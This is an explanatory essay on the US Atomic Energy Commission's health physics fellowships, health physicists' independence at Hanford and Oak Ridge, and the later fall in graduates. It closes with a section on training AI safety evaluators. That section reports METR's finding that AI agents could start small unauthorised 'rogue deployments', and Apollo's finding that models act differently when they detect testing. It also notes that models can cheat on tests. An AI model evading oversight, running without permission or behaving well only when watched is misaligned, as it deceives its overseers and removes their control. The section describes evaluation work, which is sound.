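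The programme's value depends heavily on how many fellows were in that position. Since 82% of the fellows stayed in the field, the AEC paid about $8,100 for each one who stayed. If half of those would have become health physicists anyway, it paid about $16,200 for each extra one, and if nine-tenths would have, about $81,000. These figures are in the prices of the time. Even $81,000 might have been worth paying if the fellows were much better at the job than people who learned it at work, but nobody measured that either.

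The fellows' job was to limit people's exposure to radiation, so the obvious test of the fellowships was whether they did. The government collected annual figures on the doses that contractors' workers received, and published some of them in a report now held by the Department of Energy (2014). The data had problems, including an error in one large contractor's records that meant the totals for 1966 and 1967 had to be corrected. Contractors also did not have to break down their figures by type of facility until 1974, after the fellowships had ended, and many could not adjust their systems in time to comply fully.

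Better records alone would not have settled the matter. A site's doses could fall because it was making less plutonium or because the AEC had tightened the limits. Well-run sites may also have found it easier to attract former fellows, so low doses may partly explain the hiring rather than result from it. Recorded doses might even rise after a good health physicist arrived, because he would find exposures that his predecessor had missed. Serious accidents are harder to overlook, but there were too few to compare sites.

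A fairer test would have tracked the doses of workers doing the same job, such as changing filters or repairing pumps, before and after their site hired someone with formal training, and compared them with doses at a similar site that had not. The contractors kept dose records for individual workers, and the consortium knew where most of its former fellows worked, but there is no sign in Pollard and colleagues' history or ORAU's review that anyone tried to combine the two.

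## Could health physicists challenge the organisations that employed them?

Health physicists could often persuade their employers to handle radiation more safely, and at Hanford they helped cut one of the worst releases about a thousandfold. They had much less power to warn the public or to stop something the AEC or the armed forces badly wanted. Some of them also took part in secret releases and in experiments on people, so they sometimes shared the blame with their employers.

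### An agency with conflicting duties

Mazuzan and Walker (1984) point out in *Controlling the Atom* that regulation was only one of the AEC's three main duties. Strict regulation could make the other two, developing weapons and promoting atomic energy, slower and more expensive.

A health physicist could depend on the AEC for his whole career. It paid for his fellowship, owned the laboratory where he spent the summer and funded the contractor that gave him his first job. It also wrote many of the rules he enforced. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, G. William Morgan, the AEC official who helped set up the fellowships, was also instrumental in establishing its main radiation protection regulation. According to Kathren and Tarr, the only two outsiders on the Health Physics Society's first permanent board were G. W. C. Tait, of Canada's Chalk River nuclear laboratory,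 and R. G. Gallaghar, of the Liberty Mutual insurance company.

The AEC's system of training and employment could have discouraged dissent. Fellows learned the subject largely from people the AEC paid, and may have come to see its methods as the only sensible ones. A health physicist who quarrelled with one contractor might have had to ask another for work. Without a security clearance, he could not work at most AEC sites. He also could not lawfully publish much of what he knew, because it was secret. These are inferences from how the system was arranged. The consortium's surveys of former fellows recorded where they worked, but there is no sign that it asked whether they had ever disagreed with an employer.

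The AEC's influence over the society weakened with time. By 1974, only four of the society's 15 directors and officers came from the AEC or its contractors, while seven were academics.

### Iodine at Hanford

The best-documented cases come from the *ACHRE Report*, issued in October 1995 by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a federal inquiry into secret radiation experiments and releases. Chapter 11 describes what Hanford's health physicists did about iodine-131, a radioactive gas that escaped when the plant dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it between 1944 and 1947.

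To reduce the danger, the health physicists released the gas in weather that would carry it away from the ground near the plant, let the fuel stand for longer so that more of the iodine decayed, and from 1948 used scrubbers or filters to remove iodine from the exhaust. By 1949 daily releases had fallen by a factor of 1,000 from their wartime peak. The health physicists and the AEC wanted the same thing in this case, and the agency deserves some of the credit. It reviewed safety at its sites soon after taking over, and the head of its working group on stack gases wanted the limit set at zero for the time being.

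Health physicists did not challenge their employers when the Air Force needed a large release of radioactive gas from Hanford. In September 1949 Jack Healy, a Hanford health physicist, noticed odd readings from an air filter he had put on a nearby mountain. He worked out from the rate of decay that the radioactivity came from a recent nuclear explosion, which turned out to be the first Soviet bomb. The Air Force now wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off, and to practise by tracking Hanford's. But Hanford's emissions had become too low for this, and in earlier trials aircraft had lost track of its gases within two miles.

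The result was the "Green Run" of 3 December 1949, named after the fresh, or green, fuel that Hanford dissolved. Operators normally let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days, but this time they waited only 16. Iodine-131 loses half its activity in about eight days, so a quarter of it remained, compared with about one part in 2,400 after 90 days. The operators also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine. Together, these changes sent about 8,000 curies of iodine up the stack, roughly 6,000 times as much as the same fuel would have released under the usual practice.

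Healy himself decided to go ahead, although the weather was not what the planners had asked for. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The gas stayed in the area for several days, and readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then permitted for permanent contamination. Herbert Parker, who ran radiation protection at Hanford, reported that the risk to personnel had been negligible, but that the results had come close enough to significant levels that his staff "would resist a proposed repetition".

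Parker objected in a monthly report after the release, and information about the Green Run stayed secret until 1986. It is hard to know how firmly he would have objected beforehand if he had understood the risk better. Nobody yet knew that people, especially children, would get most of their dose from milk, and Healy thought Parker would have strongly opposed the release if he had known this. The inquiry judged that the release's effects on public health were quite limited. The amount was about 1% of what Hanford had released in its worst years, when the releases were not part of an experiment.

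Hanford's staff were better at finding hazards than at telling people about them. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as a Department of Agriculture expert to measure iodine in the thyroids of farmers' animals. Two security agents came with him, and he took readings when the farmers weren't looking. In 1954 Parker warned that the authorities might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of contamination. He and others noted that a closure would look bad, and some people worried that outsiders could use figures for the river to estimate how much plutonium Hanford was making. Hanford did not warn the public or release figures about the fish until many years later.

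Parker brought up the hazard, as a health physicist should, but only with people who had their own reasons to keep quiet. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the inquiry concluded that secrecy and later failures to be honest with the public had probably done more damage than the radiation itself.

### Experiments on people

Health physicists sometimes took risks themselves. At Oak Ridge in 1943–44, workmen kept picking up pieces of uranium with their bare hands because the lead gloves were heavy and awkward. Nobody knew how much radiation from the uranium would redden the skin. Karl Morgan told the Department of Energy in 1995 that he and a few colleagues had taped discs of radioactive phosphorus to their own arms and legs, and to those of some nurses and young women who read the radiation meters. After about a week, some of the women had red,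 painful arms, and doctors saw early signs of ulcers.

Morgan and his colleagues had not asked anyone's permission. Morgan said that they should have tried the discs on animals first, and that he would take the blame. The experiment answered a question about workers' safety, which may be why they did not stop to think. Independence from management did not help here, because it let them go ahead without a second opinion.

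Accounts of a later study differ on its purpose. In 1953 William Sweet, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, began working with Oak Ridge on injecting uranium into dying patients. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' draft staff memo *Boston Project Uranium Injection Experiments* (1995) states that Oak Ridge's Health Physics Division initiated the study to get data for reconsidering the limits on workers' exposure to uranium. The Department of Energy's description of the surviving files mentions only a possible treatment for brain tumours. Both report 11 patients.

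Morgan, who ran the division at the time, remembered it differently. He thought his colleague Robert Bernard had read about work already under way in Boston and asked to join. Bernard went there with Edward Struxness, another health physicist, but Struxness soon came back and told Morgan they had quit. Morgan recalled him saying that the doctors were doing improper things that caused patients extra pain and early death. Morgan was speaking about 40 years later and warned that his memory was imperfect. If Morgan was right, Struxness behaved well in refusing to continue. But his own division may have started the study, and Morgan did not mention any complaint to an authority outside the laboratory.

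Morgan was more cautious as an adviser on the Army's tests of radiological weapons in Utah. The Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in 65 tests between 1949 and 1952. Morgan served on a safety panel chaired by Joseph Hamilton, who strongly supported the weapons. Morgan and other members worried about radioactive dust blowing around the desert, but the panel let the tests continue, partly because surveys showed that the contamination covered a limited area. The inquiry thought that a supporter of the weapons should not have chaired the panel, but that the panel as a whole had acted responsibly.

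### Morgan's 1971 paper

Morgan came into conflict with his employer near the end of his time at Oak Ridge. The AEC was promoting the liquid metal fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it uses. Morgan preferred the molten salt breeder, a reactor developed at Oak Ridge that ran on uranium-233. He planned to say so in July 1971 at an international meeting of radiation physicists.

Morgan gave his version of the episode in *The Angry Genie*, a memoir he wrote with a lawyer. Nuclear Green (2008), a blog about nuclear history, reprints a long summary of it from a review by Milton Terris. Morgan feared that lorries would carry tons of plutonium through large cities, and that terrorists could separate some and build a crude bomb. He thought uranium-233 would be harder for them to use, and it can be diluted until it is useless for weapons. He sent 250 copies of his paper ahead to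 the chairman of the meeting. While he was on holiday, the copies were destroyed and replaced with a revised version.

Morgan wrote that he was told not to say the molten salt reactor was better than the breeder. The president had just decided to spend another $30 million on a demonstration breeder, and hundreds of jobs at Oak Ridge might depend on Morgan's silence. He was afraid of losing his job, his retirement benefits and his reputation. He gave a talk on the risks of plutonium without mentioning either reactor, and later called this the biggest mistake of his life. His assistant director, Walter Snyder, called it censorship.

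The story is believable because Oak Ridge's managers had good reason to fear offending the AEC. According to Nuclear Green, the laboratory had cut its staff from 5,500 to 3,800 in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Its director, Alvin Weinberg, lost his job in 1972. Nuclear Green (2010) blames a group that included Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor research, but the blogger was a childhood friend of Weinberg's son and is hardly neutral.

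However, the details come from Morgan's own account. The same blogger warns that Morgan had "some very large axes to grind". The list of topics in his interview, the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Studies* (1995), does not include the dispute, though he said he was keeping some material for his book. The paper was also partly about which reactor the government should build, and Morgan's laboratory had a stake in that, so his managers might have seen the paper as lobbying. But he had spent nearly 30 years studying what radioactive materials do inside the body, so he was well qualified to discuss a plan to produce far more plutonium.

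Morgan also overstated what was at stake. He suggested that if he had stood firm, the world might never have had reactors like those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Neither was a fast breeder, and Three Mile Island was already under construction in 1971.

### Why did he leave?

Morgan left Oak Ridge in 1972, and accounts of why differ. CCNR's *Karl Morgan*, a page from a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power, says he resigned when his superiors ordered him to suppress information about how toxic plutonium is. nonuclear.se's *Karl Z. Morgan, Father of Health Physics*, from another campaign site, says he resigned so that he could testify for people harmed by radiation. The laboratory's obituary, the ORNL Reporter's *K.Z. Morgan, health physics pioneer, dies* (1999), gives 1972 as his last year as director and mentions no dispute.

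Morgan's own account supports none of the dramatic versions of his departure. In 1995 he told the Department of Energy that he had left at retirement, and complained that the laboratory had not offered him even a token job afterwards because he was "never a yes-man". He turned 65 in September 1972. The claim about plutonium's toxicity also contradicts his memoir, which says that he did talk about the risks of plutonium and left out the comparison of reactors. The dispute may have made him more willing to leave, but there is no good evidence that he resigned over it.

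### The critic and his critics

Morgan moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology, where he taught until 1983. By 1995 he had testified in more than 150 court cases, mostly for people who believed that radiation had injured them. He was on the winning side in the case of Karen Silkwood, a plutonium worker whose family sued her employer, and in a class action over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He implied that his side lost most of the other cases. He accused government lawyers of running courses to teach health physicists how to defeat such claims, though he had not attended one.

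He denied being against nuclear energy. He thought the United States had built power reactors on land at least 30 years too soon and should not have put them near large cities. He also believed the permissible doses he had helped to set were too high.

One reason was research by Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist. Morgan chaired a fund that paid for research on low doses with money from the Three Mile Island case, which had grown to more than $15 million with interest. The fund gave Stewart about $2 million to compare nuclear workers' film badge records with their death certificates. Getting the data from the government then took ten years. Morgan said he had fought constant pressure at Oak Ridge to shred such records. He thought the results showed too many cancers among people who had stayed within the limits.

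The main scientific objection is that such an effect is very hard to measure. A common estimate is that 100 rem, received gradually, adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 1 rem adds 0.05 points to a risk that is already around 20%. Smoking, or employers' tendency to hire healthy people, can easily hide or imitate a difference that small. Morgan's view that no dose is completely safe is a reasonable assumption for setting limits, and many of his opponents would have accepted it for that purpose. But the assumption does not show that radiation caused a particular plaintiff's cancer, which is what a court has to decide.

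Other experts disagreed with Morgan on specific questions. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered evaporating contaminated water from Three Mile Island, Morgan argued that the tritium in it was far more dangerous than the official figures implied. He had chaired the committee behind those figures for 20 years. Lauriston Taylor, his old ally from the national protection committee, advised the other side, and the commission chose to evaporate the water. Morgan also criticised a radiation treatment for cancer patients at Oak Ridge. According to the editors' notes to his Department of Energy interview, Clarence Lushbaugh and a colleague named Sipe, who had both worked on the treatment, vigorously denied that it was unethical.

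His late statements need checking. He blamed Three Mile Island partly on energy stored in the structure of materials, which had caused a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957. But Three Mile Island had no graphite core like Windscale's, and it overheated because it lost cooling water. He also said, without offering evidence, that four women had been killed after opposing nuclear power. These statements don't make his account of 1971 false, but they are a reason to want a second witness to confirm it.

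### The case for staff on the spot

An outsider could not have done most of what Hanford's health physicists did about iodine, because the work required security clearances, instruments and a say in when the plant dissolved its fuel. An inspector who came once a year might have found that releases were too high, but would not have been there to respond when the wind changed.

After the Windscale fire, British officials told Morgan that they had been slow to send up aircraft to map the fallout, and had made people enter a controlled area to exchange information. When they did survey from the air, they found that contaminated milk was coming from a far larger area than they had thought. In response, Morgan set up an information centre outside Oak Ridge's controlled area and arranged for members of his division who had pilots' licences to be airborne within half an hour. He complained that the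 AEC never passed these lessons on to reactor operators elsewhere, so his influence may have been limited to Oak Ridge.

Access to data did not ensure that people did the basic work. In 1997 the Department of Energy admitted that until 1989 it had never calculated the doses its weapons workers received from material they had inhaled or swallowed, according to IEER, a research group critical of the weapons plants. The raw data were often in the files. Health physicists could check whether workers were within the limits on radioactive material in the body without calculating a dose, but a worker who later fell ill would have wanted to know the dose.

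Uranium miners were among the people at greatest risk, and they had no resident health physicists to protect them. According to the chapter on the miners in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, the AEC set off a rush to the Colorado Plateau in 1948 by promising to buy, at a guaranteed price, all the uranium ore that anyone mined. Hundreds of mines opened. A statement from the Senate Special Committee on Aging later charged that the AEC had known the mines were unsafe and badly ventilated, and that nobody had done anything significant about it. The AEC had a strong interest in cheap ore, and private mines lacked the kind of safety staff that Hanford had.

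Another defence is that the AEC did not choose all the limits. National and international committees published their own, so a health physicist could cite a limit that his manager had not set. But these committees were less separate from the AEC than they looked. Morgan led the internal exposure groups of both the national and international committees for about 20 years, mostly while he was at Oak Ridge. He said they chose him partly because Argonne and Hanford had more or less automatically adopted the levels he set at his own laboratory.

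### What could ethics and certification protect?

Certification began too late to affect the Green Run or the start of the Boston study. Earlier certification might not have made much difference. Healy, who later received credit for developing the certifying board's code of ethics, had decided to go ahead with the Green Run. Someone who took professional ethics seriously could still approve a risky release when his government asked for it and he did not fully understand the danger.

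A certificate helped a health physicist who wanted to leave, because it was evidence of competence that a new employer could check. Where a state or city required certified staff, an employer also could not easily replace a certified health physicist with someone more compliant. But the board contacted applicants' supervisors, so anyone seeking a certificate had a reason to avoid falling out with his boss until he had it.

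The board could judge individual health physicists, but it had no power over the AEC or its contractors. It could not declassify a report, restore a security clearance, pay a pension or make an employer tell workers the truth. According to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989), a Senate committee found that an AEC advisory panel had rejected a proposal that included medical aid for former workers with radiation-related illnesses. The panel wanted departing workers to hear instead about the care the AEC had taken to protect them.

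In 1971 Morgan was certified and as eminent as anyone in his profession, but if his account is right, he still changed his talk because he feared for his job and pension. A former fellow in his first job would have had less to lose but far less standing to object. Such a fellow needed someone outside the plant with a clearance and the power to act on a complaint, and he needed to know that his managers could not end his career for making it.

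## What happened to the supply after the AEC stopped paying?

The number of health physics graduates kept rising for two years after the AEC closed its fellowships in 1973. In the mid-1990s universities were still awarding more than 300 health physics degrees a year, over twice as many as in 1966. The number then fell steeply, to 79 in 2022. Losing the fellowships may have done some harm, but it can't by itself explain a decline that began about 20 years later.

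### Why did the AEC stop?

Pollard and colleagues don't explain why the AEC ended its special fellowships. The decision also covered nuclear engineers, so the AEC was more likely following a general retreat from paying for graduate study than concluding that it had trained enough health physicists.

Pollard and colleagues date an abrupt change in federal funding for basic research to 1970. In April 1971 The Harvard Crimson's *Reduction in Federal Aid Spurs GSAS* described a substantial nationwide cut in federal grants to graduate students. The National Science Foundation was awarding 1,850 fellowships that year, 400 fewer than the year before. In its 1971 annual report, the foundation announced the first steps in what was likely to be "a major reorientation" of its graduate support. It had concentrated almost entirely on students pursuing research degrees, and now wanted professional education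 in science to meet current needs. Health physics fellowships would have suited that aim well, which makes it more likely that the AEC ended them to save money.

The cuts continued after the AEC made its decision. According to Physics Today's *Budget* (April 1973), most of the AEC's national laboratories were about to lose funding. In 1974 the administration proposed ending all support from the Department of Health, Education and Welfare for training researchers. One reason, according to a March 1975 memo (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975), was that the government was spending $200 million a year on students in the life sciences and not doing the same for students in other fields. Nobody can show that AEC officials thought this way in 1972, but the same objection would have applied to their fellowships.

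Health physics lost a second source of money at almost the same time. The Public Health Service gave universities training grants in radiation protection from the early 1960s until 1972, according to Pryor's *The WARP Initiative*, an account of a 2013 workshop on the supply of radiation specialists. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the AEC's withdrawal from the effect of losing these grants.

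### Graduates since 1966

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), which ORAU manages for the Department of Energy, runs a national survey of health physics courses. ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data* (2017) covers the 50 years from 1966. Exact counts for some years come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Health Physics Enrollments Decreased at all Levels in 1996* (1997), ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2008 Data* (2009), Oak Ridge Today's *Overall number of health physics degrees drops to lowest level* (2016) and ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2021* (2023). Degree counts below combine bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. Enrolment counts exclude undergraduates in their first two years.

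| Year | Students enrolled | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | no figure | over 125 |
| 1975 | nearly 1,200 | over 400 |
| 1996 | 920 | 329 |
| 2000 | just under 400 | 136 |
| 2001 | no figure | 131 |
| 2007 | nearly 700 | 198 |
| 2015 | about 400 | 136 |
| 2022 | about 410 | 79 |

ORISE's 50-year report gives the 2015 total as about 150 degrees rather than 136, possibly because of the several data revisions it mentions. Universities awarded 20% more degrees in 2015 than in 1966 if the higher figure is right, but only about 9% more if the lower one is.

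The number of health physics courses grew from 29 in 1966 to 58 in 1975. It was still 52 in 1996 but had fallen to 22 by 2015. The latest ORISE survey contacted 19 courses and found that only 12 had students and that six universities had closed their courses or were closing them. One of the six was the University of Tennessee, which had awarded the most health physics degrees of any university in 2015.

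Tennessee had also been one of the 18 universities in the AEC's programme in 1971–72. Eleven of those were still in the 1996 survey, though Rutgers had suspended its course. Vanderbilt and Rochester, where the fellowships began, were missing from it. In 2021 and 2022, Purdue was the only one of the 18 to report any health physics degrees. Some of the others may still teach health physics as part of a degree in nuclear engineering or another subject, which the survey could miss.

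So few courses are left that one university can change the national total substantially. Oregon State awarded 44 of the country's 100 health physics degrees in 2021 and 21 of the 79 in 2022. The combined total for all other universities rose from 56 to 58, so Oregon State accounted for the entire national decline that year.

Enrolment in 2022 was about the same as in 2015, but universities awarded 42% fewer degrees. More students may have been studying part-time or dropping out, or a few larger classes may not yet have reached their final year. ORISE did not expect a recovery. It thought universities might award fewer than 30 bachelor's degrees in 2023, and that graduate degrees would stay near or below their recent level. At the end of 2025, the web page for ORISE's *Health Physics Enrollments and Degrees Survey* still listed no year later than 2022.

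### Did losing the fellowships cause the decline?

Any fall in degrees would naturally have come some time after the closure, because students who started with AEC money in 1971 could have been finishing doctorates in 1975. But most fellows held their awards for only a year or two, so if master's courses had depended on the fellowships, the number of master's degrees should have dropped by about 1974.

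ORISE's figures for the separate degrees are inconsistent for 1975. ORISE counts 76 doctorates that year and reports that bachelor's degrees were fewer than doctorates in every year up to then, so at least 250 of the 400 or more degrees must have been master's. But ORISE also reports that master's degrees peaked at a little over 200, in the mid-1990s. At least one of these statements is wrong, so ORISE's figures don't show what happened to master's degrees just after the closure.

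The fellowships were also too few to account for the peak. The AEC's 910 fellows averaged about 36 a year, which would have been less than a third of the graduates in 1966 and less than a tenth of those in 1975. Most of the growth between those years must have come from students who paid in some other way.

Of the degrees, doctorates best fit the explanation that supply fell because the AEC stopped paying. Their number fell from 76 in 1975 to 39 in 1996 and five in 2011, and few people can study for four or five years without a stipend. The loss of AEC money probably contributed to the early part of that fall. But the Public Health Service's grants had also ended, and the number rose to 18 in 2015 without any return of the AEC's fellowships.

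Bachelor's degrees rose instead, to a peak of nearly 165 in 1978. That was also the last year for three decades in which anyone ordered a new commercial reactor in the United States, and ORISE thinks the two were connected. Students who graduated in 1978 had chosen their subject before the orders stopped, so the final order can hardly have influenced their choice. But bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering peaked in the same year, which suggests that students in both subjects were responding to the state of the industry. The AEC's fellowships were for people who already had a bachelor's degree, so their closure is unlikely to have caused the later fall in bachelor's degrees.

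Another common explanation is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Alarm sounded over declining US radiation professional workforce*, a 2023 Physics Today article, cites Emily Caffrey, who directs the health physics course at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, among those who blame it. The accident may have discouraged some students, but enrolment was fairly stable into the early 1980s. After a dip, it returned to about 1,100 in 1994, not far below the 1975 peak.

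Enrolment in health physics then fell by almost two-thirds between 1994 and 2000, and the number of master's students fell by 19% in 1996 alone. The Health Physics Society's *Human Capital Crisis Task Force Report* (2004) attributed the shortage of graduates mainly to a lack of money for university research and teaching. The society had a reason to favour this explanation, because it was lobbying for such money. But its report also cites a survey of nuclear engineering departments, where undergraduate enrolment had dropped by 72% since 1992. Since both subjects shrank in the 1990s, the declines probably had a common cause, and it is unlikely to have been a decision the AEC took in 1972.

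Numbers recovered in the 2000s, when utilities were planning new reactors, and fell again as cheap natural gas, renewable energy and slow growth in electricity demand made those plans less attractive. But the reactor market can't explain the whole decline. According to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, bachelor's degrees fell by 25% in nuclear engineering between 2012 and 2022, to 454, and by 74% in health physics, from 82 to 21.

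Size may partly explain the difference. Kathryn Higley of Oregon State told the 2013 workshop that university courses were getting much less of their money from state governments and much more from students' fees, which put small courses at a disadvantage. A department that could count on a class of AEC fellows would have been harder to close. The end of the fellowships could therefore have done its damage slowly, by leaving courses exposed to the next slump. This is plausible, but the dates can't confirm it because they don't show how many courses would have survived if the AEC had kept paying.

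### Later federal money

After the AEC's break-up in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the laboratories passed to an energy research agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Both agencies had reason to want health physicists, but neither had the AEC's responsibility for the whole field. As late as 2008, a committee of the American Physical Society recommended that the government make one agency the steward of university courses in nuclear science and engineering, with stable long-term funding.

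The Department of Energy continued to support graduate students who did research at its laboratories, though not specifically health physicists. In 2002 Beverly Cook, an assistant secretary at the department, agreed with the Health Physics Society that a shortage could harm workers, the public and the quality of health care. Two years later the society's task force was still recommending that the society work with the department to find money for university courses.

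By 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was paying for scholarships, fellowships and new courses through its Integrated University Program, and the Health Physics Society was urging Congress to continue the funding. A separate law, *Section 2015a* of the U.S. Code, lets the Commission pay for students who agree to work for it afterwards. Under *Section 2015b*, those who break the agreement must repay everything with interest, unless the Commission waives the debt. This protects the Commission against paying to train other employers' staff, but it also means that the scheme does little for hospitals, universities and state governments, which all hired people the AEC had trained.

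None of this restored the number of health physics degrees. Universities awarded 188 in both 2012 and 2013, and fewer than half as many in 2022. The grants may have kept some courses open for longer, but showing that would require comparing universities that received them with similar ones that did not.

### How many graduates does the country need?

The Health Physics Society's task force estimated in 2004 that about 6,700 people worked in radiation protection. (Pryor later gave this as the number of new people needed, apparently by mistake.) If each worked for 40 years and retirements were evenly spread, about 167 would retire every year. The task force counted only 122 graduates in 2002, down from 270 in 1995. Its counts are lower than the national survey's, perhaps because it used a narrower definition, but both show a fall of more than half.

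This calculation overstates the need for graduates, because much of the work doesn't require a degree. Nuclear power plants employed 2,940 permanent radiation protection staff, and sought a four-year degree in health physics or a related field for only 12% of those jobs. Without the other 88%, the total falls to about 4,100 people and the retirements to about 103 a year. On that basis, 122 graduates would have been enough if nearly all of them had gone into the field.

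Testimony to Congress in 2003 predicted that demand for health physicists in nuclear energy would exceed supply by 210% over the next ten years. But most employers at the 2013 workshop reported that they had enough staff. Federal agencies were short mainly of mid-career staff and worried about retirements and emergencies. In medicine, supply and demand seemed to be in balance. The prediction failed partly because several reactors had closed and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had delayed new ones. Nuclear utilities had also helped local colleges train technicians and health physicists.

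The case for a real shortage is stronger now. Even 103 retirements a year is more than the 79 graduates of 2022. About a fifth of recent graduates were going on to further study or research posts, and none were still looking for work. In 2004 about 82% of the radiation staff at power plants were between 35 and 55, so they are now roughly between 57 and 77. Many must have retired already, and most of the rest soon will.

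Caffrey told Physics Today in 2023 that "shortage is an understatement". Yet the same article reports that of 3,700 to 3,800 radiation protection staff at nuclear plants, only 400 had to have a four-year degree in health physics or a related field. *Shortage of Radiation Protection Specialists*, a warning from the Texas advisory board TRAB, also notes that most health physicists come from other fields, such as engineering, and can learn on the job or in short courses. Counting degrees therefore shows how many people specialise early but misses most of those who enter the work.

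### New reactors and new rules

Demand began to rise again in the mid-2020s. In August 2026, AAHP's *The Nuclear Industry Is Hiring. Here’s Why Certified Health Physicists Are Ready* quoted Dan Sowers, who manages radiation protection at the reactor company Westinghouse. He saw growth across the whole fuel supply chain, from uranium mining to fuel production. AAHP is the academy of certified health physicists, so it has an interest in advertising demand for them, but companies are developing new reactors and expanding fuel production. They will have to compete for graduates with hospitals, which hired almost a third of those in ORISE's latest survey, while nuclear utilities and other nuclear employers hired about a tenth.

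The government was also trying to loosen the rules that health physicists apply. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations. In *Radiation Protection*, an article on a site that campaigns against nuclear power, Webb (2026) says the order called on the Commission to abandon the principle that no dose is completely safe. Webb thinks the existing limits are already too weak and objects that the Commission's 2026 proposals would weaken them further. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection*, von Hippel (2026) argues that the administration's dislike of regulation has given prominence to a fringe theory that low doses are good for people.

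The effect on jobs is uncertain. Every reactor would still need people to measure doses and keep records, whatever the limit. But employers now also pay health physicists to keep doses well below the limits, and might want fewer health physicists if the rules no longer required that. Students may hesitate to specialise in radiation protection while the government is reducing it, even if jobs are plentiful.

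New courses could not produce graduates in time to meet the first wave of demand. A student who starts a two-year master's degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2029, and a university that wants to reopen a closed course must first find someone to teach it. Until then, reactor companies will probably hire physicists and engineers who learn health physics on the job, as the AEC's contractors did in the 1940s.

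## Who trains AI safety evaluators now?

Most AI safety evaluators seem to learn on the job, after being hired for their skill in software engineering or machine learning. They test AI systems, or review a developer's evidence about them, to judge whether the systems could cause serious harm. Charities and AI companies fund short fellowships and courses that help people enter the field, but no government has set up a standard training route like the AEC's. Demand for evaluators rose sharply in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

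### The evaluator's tasks

An evaluator first has to turn a general worry, such as "AI might escape human control", into a claim that evidence could support or undermine. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asked more narrowly whether AI agents working inside an AI company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

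Running the tests is mostly engineering. METR's August 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, lists work such as connecting a model to a "scaffold", the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. To check the results, evaluators read transcripts of what the model did and look for bugs. A model may appear to fail because a tool crashed, or appear to succeed because it cheated. Evaluators also graph the results and write them up for developers, regulators and the public.

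A model that fails a fair test may still have the ability being tested, because its score also depends on its tools, its instructions and the computing power the evaluator allows. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's warning that lower-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it can carry out a certain cyberattack 2% of the time, an evaluator who tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance. Even 30 failures in a row would not rule out a success rate of nearly 10%. An attacker with more money than the evaluator could make more attempts.

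A score alone means little to an outsider. OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim a test was meant to check, and notes that the software around a model can change its performance. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds that evaluators should disclose how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results.

Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, found this in joint work with OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, so an evaluator may also need to examine how the model behaves in ordinary use or what happened during its training.

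Some evaluators review a developer's risk report or safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). This takes less coding and more judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

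The tests also go out of date quickly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. By August 2026 models were close to the limit of what it could measure, so METR was building a replacement. In an advertisement, METR also admitted that it could not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed a regulator would need.

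### Employers and pay

Nobody appears to have counted AI safety evaluators across all their employers. The clearest figure is for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its parent department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that AISI had just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Some of those staff presumably do research rather than run tests. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (about $161 million), according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. In a job advertisement from summer 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks.

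The AI Security Institute built its team largely by recruiting experienced people. It says its technical staff come from leading companies, universities and nonprofits. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

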